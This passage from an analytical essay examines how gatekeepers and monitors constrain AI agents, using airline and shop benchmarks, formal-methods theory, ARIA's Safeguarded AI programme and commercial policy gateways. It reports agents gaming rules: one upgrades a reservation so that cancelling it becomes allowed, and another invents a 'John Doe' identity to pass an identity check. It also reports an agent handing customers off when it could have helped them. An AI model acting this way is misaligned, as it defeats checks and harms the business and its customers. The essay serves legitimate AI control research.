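The comparison with law overstates how well gatekeepers would work in one respect. Most nurses and airline clerks share the purposes of the rules they work under, and they act slowly enough for complaints to correct them. An agent that finds a gap in the rules can exploit it thousands of times before anyone rules on the first case. Young proposes building limits on speed, force and reach into hardware, so that no argument can persuade the system to ignore them. These limits would suit a robot but would not stop the refund email, which requires no force.

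### Definition, facts or values

The refund email shows that a missing definition of harm is not the main obstacle, because two definitions are available and both give the same result when applied to the same inputs. The soldier and the two sharpshooters show that the definitions still have faults, but an airline could still use them.

With HIPAA, the obstacle is establishing the facts. Congress and the regulators have settled most of the questions of value, and logicians have formalized the resulting rules. The remaining difficulty is largely in determining what people intended, believed or suspected, which logs don't record. Better records would partly help, but a sender who wants to get around the rule can falsely enter "treatment" in the purpose field.

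*Trilemma* defines deception and disclosure, and the researchers knew every relevant fact because they had planted them all. An agent still could not be honest, keep Alice's secret and get her the task she wanted all at once. The definitions don't determine which of the three it should give up. People would disagree about this too, and some would say it depends on how badly Bob behaved.

A decision about values can sometimes remove the need to establish difficult facts. If the airline decides that customers are entitled to hear about their refunds, the gatekeeper no longer has to estimate who would have claimed one. The airline can replace "do not harm the customer" with the rule "if the fare rules allow a refund, the email must state the amount and how to claim it", which a program can enforce with a database query and a fairly simple check of the text.

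That rule covers only one kind of omission, though, and a general agent will meet many kinds, in businesses and countries with different expectations. Each needs its own default. For example, a waiter in Chicago can expect a tip that a waiter in Copenhagen cannot. The largest obstacle is therefore that people have not yet made most of the value judgments that the formulas require. They would disagree about some of these judgments and, if Hart is right, cannot make others until they face a specific case.

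## Whether blocking unsafe steps yields safe and useful work

Suppose the airline has made its value judgments and written down every rule that a program can check, and a gatekeeper blocks each tool call that would break a rule. The permitted calls may still together produce a result the airline would never have accepted. The blocks may also prevent the agent from finishing anyone's request.

### What a monitor can enforce

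Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce only by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls, reference monitors and gatekeepers that read an agent's trace all work this way. Such a monitor can use only the current trace up to the present step, so it has to stop an unacceptable beginning even if the agent would have put things right later. It also has to reach its verdict after a finite number of steps.

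Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property, which is a narrower use of "safety" than the everyday one. A rule G is a safety property if, for every trace σ that breaks it, there is a step i such that

σ[..i] followed by τ breaks G, for every continuation τ,

where σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. In words, some finite beginning of the trace already contains the violation, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The airline's rule about checking for flown flights before a cancellation is a safety property, because an unchecked cancellation breaks it for good.

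"Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen. It is not a safety property, because no finite trace breaks it. However long a customer has waited, the agent could still pay tomorrow. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

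Adding a deadline doesn't solve this. "Pay the refund within seven days" is a safety property, because the agent has definitely violated it if seven days pass without payment. But a monitor that only blocks actions can't enforce it, since the agent can miss the deadline by doing nothing. A monitor that could issue refunds itself could enforce the deadline, but somebody would then have to check its payments too.

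Ruling out more traces never breaks a safety property, so a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than it needs to, even one that permits nothing. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which describes a verifier for the commands an agent runs on a computer, notes that refusing everything is trivially safe but useless. Completing a customer's request is a liveness property, so blocking alone can't ensure it.

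A correct block can cause harm if it comes halfway through a task. Suppose an insured customer falls ill and wants to fly a week later. The agent cancels her reservation, which the rules allow. It then tries to book the new flight with a card that isn't in her profile, which the rules forbid, so the gatekeeper blocks the booking. She now has no flight, even though every call that ran was permitted.

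### Rules that compare several traces

Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule about individual traces combines a safety property with a liveness property. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) study rules about the whole set of possible traces, which they call hyperproperties. Their main example is noninterference, a secrecy rule requiring that if everything the users with secret clearance did were deleted, the other users would see no difference. Under this rule, whether a trace is acceptable depends on what else the system could have done.

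The airline's agent could break such a rule without disclosing any record. Suppose a stranger asks whether a certain politician is flying to Denver on Friday. If she is, the gatekeeper blocks the answer, and the agent replies that it can't discuss the matter. If she isn't, the agent replies that it found no booking. The refusal contains no personal details, but it gives her away because the agent would otherwise have said something else. The rule the airline needs is

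reply(t) = reply(t′)

for any two traces t and t′ that differ only in whether she has a booking. The monitor sees one of these traces, and the other never happens.

Some hyperproperties are easier to handle, such as Clarkson and Schneider's example of a limit on the average response time over all of a system's executions. An airline could treat all its conversations as one long trace and watch the running average. This doesn't work for the politician example, because no log records the reply the agent would have given in other circumstances.

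In practice, monitors protect secrets by enforcing a stricter safety property that implies the secrecy rule. The airline could forbid its agent to tell strangers whether anyone is on any flight, even when no booking exists. The strict label policy tested with FORGE is a rule of this kind, which helps explain why it prevented so much ordinary work.

Clarkson and Schneider also show that restricting a system can make it less secret. Consider a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. Removing the first two options makes the program always output the secret. Restricting a system never breaks a rule about single traces, but it can break a rule about secrecy.

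### A harm made of permitted steps

Most of the airline's worries are about single traces, and a monitor could in principle enforce rules against them. The hard part is thinking of the rules. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on the *τ²-Bench* airline tasks in which a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent, which had no gatekeeper, upgraded one to business class and then cancelled both. The airline lets customers cancel business-class reservations, so the upgrade made that reservation eligible for cancellation.

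Suppose the original ticket cost $200 and the upgrade another $900. The customer pays the $900, cancels, and gets $1,100 back. The airline loses the $200 it was entitled to keep.

He and his colleagues wrote 24 formal rules for this airline, and none seems to forbid the combination. One rule allows cabin changes even on basic economy tickets. Another allows a cancellation if an earlier lookup showed the reservation in business class. The agent did break the rule about flown flights, because it never checked whether any had been flown. If it had checked, and had looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, the rules would apparently have allowed the cancellation.

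The harm is visible in a finite trace, so a monitor could enforce a rule such as "no cancellation within a day of an upgrade". But someone has to foresee that these two steps are harmful together. The agent has six tools that make changes. They can be called in 36 ordered pairs and 1,296 sequences of four, nearly all of them harmless, and each tool can also take different arguments.

People may also disagree about whether the upgrade is harmful. He and colleagues call it an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit. But the benchmark gave the run full marks because the database ended in the expected state, so the benchmark's designers may have expected the upgrade.

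### Safe success rate

A gatekeeper's block rate doesn't show how much useful work gets done, and an agent's success rate doesn't show how many rules it broke along the way. The safe success rate combines them. For n tasks, let Rᵢ be 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 if it didn't, and let Vᵢ be 1 if it broke at least one rule during the task. Then

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ (1 − Vᵢ).

If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those 60, its ordinary success rate is 60% and its safe success rate is 40%. Dantas and colleagues treat the safe success rate as the main measure of whether enforcement works. An agent that refuses everything gets credit only for tasks where refusing was right.

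"Safe" here means that the agent followed the test's rules. If those rules don't forbid the upgrade followed by a cancellation, that trick can count as a safe success.

### The verifier tax

The best-known evidence that blocking is not enough comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). It tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 shop tasks from *τ-bench*. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three set-ups, for 2,970 runs in total.

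In the simplest set-up, the agent's tool calls ran without any check. In the other two, the same model planned the next step, proposed an action and judged whether the action was acceptable. The judge had the domain's policy rules in only one of these two set-ups. If the judge rejected an action, the agent received the reason and tried again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposed action ran anyway.

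A program then searched the logs for violations in which the agent changed something before checking the customer's identity, made an irreversible change without the customer's explicit approval, or invented an identifier. The table compares agents without a check to agents whose judge had the policy rules.

| Model and domain | Success rate, unchecked → checked | Safe success rate, unchecked → checked |
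|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the judge intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, a figure from GPT-OSS-20B's shop tasks, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The unchecked agents also had almost no safe successes, and their ordinary success rates were about the same, so the table doesn't show that blocking unsafe actions made the agents useless. The checks prevented few successes, but they also failed to turn unsafe successes into safe ones. The measurable drawback was extra computation, since the checked agents used between 2.0 and 2.8 times as many tokens.

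Sah and colleagues blame the agents' inability to recover after a block. GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of the airline tasks in which its judge, with the policy rules, had blocked something, but it completed only 23% of airline tasks overall. Across all the checked runs, the success rate was 18.7% when the judge had rejected an action and nothing else had gone wrong, compared with 21.3% when there was neither a rejection nor a software error. The agents failed most tasks whether or not the judge blocked an action, though success fell to 7.7% in runs with both a rejection and a software error.

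The 94% also needs explaining, because the audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. In one unchecked run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted this, the agent gained access to an account, and the benchmark recorded a success. Sah and colleagues' published instructions require the judge to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. However well it caught other violations, the judge therefore had to approve the kind of call this agent had used to get past the identity check.

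Sah and colleagues propose a check that would help more: a program would reject any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result in the same session. A version that also accepted identifiers from the customer's own messages would reject "John Doe", since nobody in the conversation had given that name.

The study is therefore weak evidence about gatekeepers in general, and Dantas and colleagues note that nobody has replicated it independently. It does show that a high block rate can still result in almost no safe work when the check misses one common violation.

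### Verifying a plan before the first tool call

SOTERIA, the system that He and colleagues built, tries to prevent the agent from starting down a path that it can't finish. It works in five stages:

1. A language model translates the written policy into formal rules and describes what each tool requires and guarantees. People then correct and complete the result.
2. For each request, a model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan lists the tool calls, their order and the conditions for each branch.
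3. A program called Dafny tries to prove that every tool call in the plan meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a proof fails, the model gets the error and revises the plan, up to eight times.
4. A model carries out the plan, which SOTERIA presents as a flowchart of the remaining steps.
5. A monitor checks each proposed tool call against the rules. After a block, the model can use the flowchart to find another way forward.

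A plan for cancelling a reservation might look up the reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked, and cancel if the answer is 24 hours or less, but omit the required check for flown flights. Dafny verifies the plan by following each path with a symbolic record of the calls made so far. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the record contains no flown-flight check, so the proof fails. The planner can then add the check before the agent touches the database.

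This avoids part of Schneider's limit, which applies only to mechanisms that monitor a program as it runs. He excluded theorem provers because they can also analyse a program's possible futures. Dafny can therefore check that a plan which writes a file later reads it back, a requirement that no monitor can enforce by blocking the write. It could also detect a plan that cancels the ill customer's reservation before making sure her card will work, if a tool's description includes that requirement. SOTERIA rejects plans with loops, so each plan has a finite number of paths to check.

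The proof covers the plan, but in SOTERIA's normal mode the model may depart from the plan as long as each call passes the monitor. A stricter mode permits only the calls in the plan, so it also blocks harmless extra calls, such as looking up a second reservation that the customer mentioned.

The planner also assembles plans from verified parts for standard procedures, such as cancellations and refunds, so it doesn't have to write each plan from scratch. In a test on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with these parts, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

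### What SOTERIA achieved

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: the 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks from *τ²-Bench*, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon that involve files, documents and computer commands. They compared it with an agent that had no gatekeeper and with three existing gatekeeper systems, one that used a language model as a judge and two that checked formal rules. The table shows safe success rates, with the best of these four alternatives on the left of each arrow.

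| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

SOTERIA's average safe success rate was about 47%, compared with 27% for the best alternative. It conformed to the rules in every task, while no alternative exceeded 93% conformance on any benchmark. As with Agent-C, perfect conformance mainly shows that the monitor works.

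The success rates are more informative, but they partly reflect guidance from SOTERIA's plan rather than safety. Without a gatekeeper, Claude Opus 4.6 made the required change in only 57% of the shop tasks that needed one, and it often handed customers to a human when it could have helped them. In one task, it identified the customer, the order and the replacement item over eleven tool calls, then stopped without making the change. With SOTERIA, it made the change in every task that needed one, because the plan specified what to do next.

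He and colleagues also added the components one at a time. For Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, a verified plan built from standard parts gave a safe success rate of 38%. Adding the monitor raised this to 62%, while the share of tasks completed, with or without violations, stayed at 62%. The monitor therefore removed the violations without reducing the completion rate, which is strong evidence that blocking unsafe steps needn't prevent an agent from finishing its tasks.

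SOTERIA's lead over simpler monitors is less certain. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts at each plan instead of eight. SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a monitor without plans, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. However, AgentSpec conformed in only 91.2% of tasks.

SOTERIA also reduced the share of Toolathlon tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed, from 30.2% without a gatekeeper to 18.6%. Working alone, the model completed only 11.6% of the tasks without breaking a rule, so the safe success rate was still higher with SOTERIA. But many of the Toolathlon rules are precautions, such as listing a directory before writing a file. Breaking one may do no harm, in which case a user might reasonably prefer the agent that finished more tasks.

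SOTERIA also replans at each turn of a conversation. With Claude Opus 4.6, this raised the average cost of an airline task from about 32 to 80 cents. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, the cost fell from 97 to 43 cents.

### Why the two results differ

The models account for a large part of the difference. Without gatekeepers, the models in SOTERIA's test completed between 48% and 64% of the airline tasks, while the two in the verifier-tax study completed fewer than 30%. An agent that can't complete a task without restrictions is unlikely to complete it when unsafe steps are blocked.

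The checks also differed. Sah and colleagues asked the model to judge its own proposals, whereas SOTERIA's monitor evaluates formulas. SOTERIA's plan also gives the agent a way to continue after a block. This probably helps, but it isn't always necessary. FORGE's agents had no such plan and still finished most of the airline runs in which the monitor blocked a call.

The two studies also count different things as violations. SOTERIA's shop rules require the agent to look up the customer by email, or by name and postcode, before making a change. They don't require the name to come from the customer, so the John Doe lookup would satisfy them. Sah and colleagues also count it as a violation if the agent makes a change without the customer's explicit "yes", but SOTERIA's airline rules don't include this requirement. Some runs that He and colleagues would record as safe successes would therefore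 fail Sah and colleagues' audit. Nobody has scored both systems against the same rules.

SOTERIA's rules also had more human help than a typical deployment might get. The researchers spent a few hours on each benchmark checking the written policy clause by clause, and they corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. This is a sensible way to write a policy, but the test therefore doesn't show how the first version would have performed on new tasks.

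Their coverage check included only rules that concern changes to data and that a program can enforce from the record of tool calls. The rules for sending an email in Toolathlon require a subject, a body and a recipient address containing "@", so a misleading email could satisfy all of them. Sah and colleagues' audit doesn't check whether messages are true either, so neither study measures whether customers end up with false beliefs. Neither study tested its gatekeeper against an agent trained to get around it.

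### Verifying that an action can be undone

In Ammann's fallback design, the black-box simplex architecture, the gatekeeper only has to show that the baseline controller could still return the system to safety, which is a weaker requirement than proving that every action is safe.

Let R be the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the baseline can bring things back to safety whatever the world model allows to happen. In a version that looks one step ahead, the gatekeeper permits an action a in state s only if

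next(s, a) ⊆ R,

where next(s, a) is the set of all states that the action might lead to. If the condition fails, the baseline takes over. As long as the system starts in R, it never leaves. A permitted action ends in R by the condition above, and the baseline can handle anything that happens from there. Each check covers only a short period, but together they protect the system indefinitely.

This works better for the ill customer than stopping the agent. Suppose the airline holds a cancelled seat for an hour, and the baseline is a program that can reinstate the reservation. If the agent fails to book the new flight, the baseline restores her old reservation. The gatekeeper doesn't have to assess why she cancelled or whether cancelling was wise.

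Designers can enlarge R by changing the tools, for example by moving deleted files to a recycle bin or delaying payments overnight. These changes have drawbacks, since an airline can't sell a seat that it is holding, but they replace a hard question about harm with an easier one about whether an undo function works. Somebody still has to notice the mistake while it can be undone.

Messages are harder. The airline can hold an email in a queue for ten minutes, and during that time it is as recoverable as a held seat. Once the customer reads it, the state of the world includes what she believes and what she does as a result. Whether the baseline can repair the damage depends on the message:

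- If the email gave the wrong gate, a correction two hours before departure will probably be enough. A correction after the gate closes won't be.
- If the email left out the customer's right to a £200 refund, the airline can still pay her, even if she never learns that she was misled.
- If the email told a stranger that a politician is on Friday's flight, nothing the airline sends afterwards will make the stranger forget it.

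To put a message in R, the verifier would need to know how quickly the reader will act and whether a correction will reach them in time. Under a cautious model of readers, almost every message would fall outside R, so the gatekeeper would again block nearly all of them.

The airline can make some messages recoverable by changing its obligations. For example, it could promise to honour anything its agent tells a customer about a refund, up to £500. The customer could then safely rely on a mistaken promise, which would cost the airline at most £500. This wouldn't help the customer whose email left out the refund, because the agent promised her nothing.

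Blocking an action can also have irreversible consequences. *Look Before You Leap* accepts that its verifier will sometimes refuse a valid command, on the grounds that a refusal is recoverable and the failure it prevents is not. This is reasonable when the agent can correct the command and rerun it a moment later. But an airline customer may have only 24 hours to cancel for free. If the gatekeeper wrongly blocks her cancellation in the last hour and an employee reads the case the next morning, she has lost her right to cancel for free unless the airline counts the time of her original request.

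## How far specifiable domains reach and what builders have chosen

An airline can write exact rules about seat inventory, fuel and crew hours, and check them against its records. It is much harder to write such rules for its letters to customers. The value of gatekeepers therefore depends on how much useful work resembles crew rostering rather than correspondence. Ammann excludes natural language but still expects the specifiable part to be larger than it first appears.

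### Many narrow applications from one workflow

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the examples of managing and controlling power grids, supply chains and research projects, where Ammann thinks the necessary scientific understanding already exists. Each application would be narrow, since a verified grid controller can't route medicines. But teams in other fields could follow the same workflow, in which they model the domain, agree on a specification, have an AI search for a plan or a controller, and check its proof. Ammann argues that enough of these narrow applications would together cover a wide range of domains.

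She also thinks some applications would matter more than their share of the economy suggests. Verified hardware, bug-free software and well-protected power and water supplies would give a hostile person or AI fewer ways to do large-scale damage.

The argument requires each new application of formal verification to take much less work than it has so far. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that few software engineers use formal verification, even for medical devices and aircraft, because proofs take a lot of labour and PhD-level training. Kleppmann expects AI to change this.

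AI will probably reduce the effort of producing proofs faster than the effort of finding out how a domain works. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry while modelling the industry's supply chains, according to *Safeguarded AI*, a web page of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A better prover would not have made those interviews unnecessary, and a team working on hospital triage would need to conduct its own interviews.

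Narrow applications can also interfere with one another. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, points out that a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. If one team verifies a grid controller for ordinary demand and another verifies a tool for planning lockdowns, a lockdown planned with that tool could invalidate the first team's assumptions. Dalrymple proposes a common modelling language that lets teams connect their models.

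The commenter who had asked Ammann for a sketch of human psychology also asked about AI systems that can exploit it. If the proposal was to use these systems only for tasks where a verifier can prove that an answer is correct and unique, the commenter wanted an estimate of the fraction of economically valuable work that qualifies. Another commenter gave the only direct reply, which included no estimate. They suggested limiting how many bits of information people receive from the AI, but admitted that nobody knows a safe limit.

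That fraction would be smaller than the share of work for which someone can write a specification, because uniqueness is a very strict condition. For instance, a grid operator usually has many acceptable schedules, and a verifier could approve any of them.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis describes a model of international strategy in which rival powers might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He thought this would require the work on these systems to take less than 15 years and to yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. A diagram puts the perceived value at 3% today and the real value after a successful programme at 20%. He assumed these percentages for an argument about incentives and didn't derive them from a survey of jobs or industries.

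The result of such a survey would also depend on whether it counted steps or whole jobs. Suppose a typical job has ten steps, and people can write an adequate specification for 90% of steps. If the steps are independent, only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of jobs can be specified completely. A company could still give the specifiable steps to an agent and the rest to its staff, so both 90% and 35% would be defensible answers.

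### What ARIA set out to show

ARIA has put £59 million behind Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple designed and Ammann now directs. In the first thesis, Dalrymple set out to challenge three claims:

1. Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.
2. Even if somebody could, training an AI system that provably met the specification would not be economically competitive.
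3. Even if developers could train such systems, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead.

The programme had a strand for each claim. One would build modelling tools for experts who are not mathematicians, another would adapt AI models to the workflow, and a third would deploy a gatekeeper in at least one organisation. Dalrymple hoped to show that the workflow could be "a viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI.

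He was more selective about where to begin. He required a domain that scientists broadly understand and can measure, and where small changes in the starting conditions don't make predictions unreliable. It also needed an existing method to compare against and potential benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. An airline's crew rosters might meet the scientific conditions, but its replies to complaints probably wouldn't, because nobody understands as well how a given customer will read them.

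Even in these domains, a specification includes choices about values. Dalrymple's example limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The formal definitions of harm require their users to choose a default action, which here is doing nothing. That default is reasonable for a controller that assists human operators. Once the controller has replaced them, doing nothing might cause a blackout, and a controller that carelessly allowed the blackout would count as harmless.

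### Why the programme changed course

In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* why he had stopped the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the needed abilities soon, and thought it more likely than not that he would have selected no team. ARIA moved the £18 million earmarked for the strand to the tools, and widened their scope to include software, hardware and multi-agent systems.

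In 2026, ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. The projects were meant to demonstrate a way to deploy AI with far less risk than an open chat interface. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper around a grid operator's own AI does not stop an attacker who uses an equally capable model without one. Strengthening the grid's software against attack helps whether or not such models are openly available.

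Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that the programme changed direction because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

One reason concerns the speed of AI development and the other concerns politics, so neither is a finding that specification failed. ARIA let the existing application projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. The programme hasn't shown that specification succeeded, though, and the cancelled call would have funded some of the most direct tests of the claim that nobody can specify real-world safety.

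The move to cybersecurity is weak evidence about the limits of specification because it fits two explanations. A sceptic could see it as a retreat to a domain where specifications are easier to write. Dalrymple gives other reasons, including faster feedback in information technology and the need to have an effect sooner. There was also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

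The programme's targets for verification have changed more clearly. In 2024, the central case was an AI system acting in the world, with a gatekeeper checking the consequences. The 2026 thesis focuses more on what AI produces, such as code, chip designs and scientific models. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations. These connections once used dedicated wires and now use the internet. The firewall's specification might require that only authorised machines can connect. A success would show that AI can help people produce verified software at scale, but it would show little about whether anyone can specify what an agent may say to a customer.

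ARIA's cybersecurity call, open until July 2026, also offered money to teams that would attack the verified systems. Their attacks should show whether the proofs left out anything an attacker can use, which a firewall's builders can't tell from the proofs alone.

### Plans for writing and auditing specifications

Ammann expects specifications to become more important as machines take over the search for proofs, because what people still have to trust will mostly be the specification and the assumptions around it. Her thesis therefore includes work on writing and auditing them.

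For writing specifications, she wants tools that help people express goals they have never put into words, or goals that are each known only partly by any one person. For example, a grid's engineers know which lines overheat, while a hospital's managers know how long their generators last. For auditing specifications, the tools would search for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, then point people to the decisions that need a human.

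Another question is whose preferences the specification should reflect. A grid controller can keep every power line below its limit by cutting off a suburb, a factory or a hospital. Physics doesn't determine which should lose power first. Ammann wants procedures for the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks, and mathematical methods for combining their preferences when they disagree or have given only partial information.

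She writes that, if this works, specifications will reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That is a demanding goal even for power cuts, and the thesis reports no results towards it yet. The thesis shows that the programme's leaders regard specification as unfinished even in the domains they consider suitable.

### Gatekeepers around agents already in use

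Companies that already use agents can't wait for that research, and the products they can buy combine exact rules with learned judgement. Amazon Web Services released one in March 2026 and describes it in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It sits in a gateway between agents and their tools, and checks each request against a policy before the tool runs.

A developer can write the policy directly in Cedar or describe it in English. If they use English, AWS has a language model draft the Cedar rules and uses mathematical analysis to validate them. According to AWS documentation, the checks look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Such analysis could prove that a rule requiring a refund to be both under £50 and over £100 never applies, but it can't detect that a manager who typed "£500" meant "£50".

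Amazon has since added rules that depend on the meaning of text and on an agent's earlier steps. HKU SPACE's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer type of policy that can restrict the order of an agent's actions and call a content check on free text. Classmethod's walkthrough, *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, shows how such a check works inside a Cedar rule. The check is a learned predicate that returns a score from 0 to 1, and the rule compares that score with a threshold.

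According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Anthropic's Claude Code combines permission rules, a model that assesses actions, and optional sandboxing by the operating system. A sandbox limits which files and network connections a program can reach, whatever commands it runs.

The components of these two products give very different assurances:

| Component | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
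|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A check on every request that passes through it | Requests that take another route, and replies that use no tool |
| Formal rules | The same decision whenever the recorded facts are the same | Whether the rules express what the institution wanted |
| Mathematical analysis of the rules | Detection of certain faults, such as a rule that can never apply | Mistakes that produce a sensible-looking rule |
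| Sandbox | No access to files or connections outside its limits, if the operating system works correctly | Harm done with the files and connections inside the limits |
| Content score or model assessment | No proven limit on mistakes | Harmful actions that the model fails to recognise |

Which guarantees still hold depends on how the designer combines the formal rules with the model. If the gatekeeper permits only actions that both allow, the model can block more actions but can't permit anything the rules forbid. If it permits any action that either allows, one mistake by the model can let through an action that the rules would have stopped.

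Requiring approval from both the rules and the model also increases false alarms. If the rules wrongly block 2% of proper actions and the model wrongly blocks 3%, the gatekeeper can block up to 5%. An airline might accept that for refunds, where an employee can take over, but not for messages about gate changes.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* favours letting models interpret and plan while an independent mechanism authorises each protected action. It argues that a model's assessment can usefully supplement the sandbox and the rules but should not replace them.

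### What an institution gains

An airline that buys an agent from a supplier usually can't retrain the model or inspect its weights, but it can still control the tools the agent uses. According to AWS, the main benefit of keeping the policy outside the agent's code is that security and compliance staff can set the rules without asking anyone to modify the agent.

The airline could therefore lower its limit on compensation during a fraud investigation and raise it afterwards. The same team could apply that limit to agents from different suppliers, and an auditor could read it without understanding how the agents work.

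The gateway can also use facts that the agent doesn't supply. AWS includes a login token in the information the gateway processes for each request. A rule that identifies the customer by this token is much harder to cheat than the medical rule that relied on a "purpose" field the agent filled in itself.

### What survives a change of model

Rules about tool calls and records should still hold when the airline switches models, because they don't refer to the model. The rule that requires a check for flown flights before a cancellation applies however careful the agent is. SOTERIA's airline rules held with all four models, although some models got much more work done than others.

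A learned predicate will keep running after the switch, but the airline would have to remeasure its error rate on the new agent's messages.

Exact rules are also worth reviewing, even though they still work as written. A more capable model may find a permitted sequence that its predecessor never tried, such as the upgrade followed by a cancellation, and expose a gap in the specification that the older model's limitations had hidden.

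### What changes with the tools and duties

Changes to tools affect the rules more directly. AWS validates drafted policies against the tool schema, the machine-readable description of each tool and its arguments, so a developer who renames a tool will probably have to revise the rules that mention it. Some of these failures are easy to notice. If the airline's flight check starts returning "unused" instead of "no flights flown", the gatekeeper will block every cancellation, and staff will find out the same day.

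A new tool can cause a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose the airline adds an "exchange" tool that cancels a reservation and issues another in a single call. The old rule covers only the "cancel" tool, so a trace in which the agent exchanges a partly flown reservation still satisfies it. If the policy blocks every tool it doesn't mention, the agent can't use the new one until somebody writes a rule for it. But if the policy only lists prohibitions, the agent can make these exchanges as soon as the tool is added.

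New tools can also be combined with old ones. If the benchmark airline adds a seventh tool that makes changes, its reviewers have 13 new ordered pairs and 1,105 new sequences of four to consider. Most will be harmless, but the reviewers can't tell which from the existing tests.

Ammann's planned infrastructure would make part of this upkeep easier. It would store models, specifications and proofs together, with a history of every change. When someone edited one of them, the system would recheck only what the edit affected and identify any constraint the edit violated. For example, an engineer who replaced a power line with a stronger one wouldn't have to verify the whole grid again.

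This works for conflicts between things people have already formalised, but a new duty may conflict with none of them. If the airline lets its agent settle claims for damaged luggage, the existing proofs about cancellations remain valid, but no rule yet defines a fair settlement or the evidence a customer must provide. The airline would have to go back to the staff who handle those claims and write that part of the specification from scratch.
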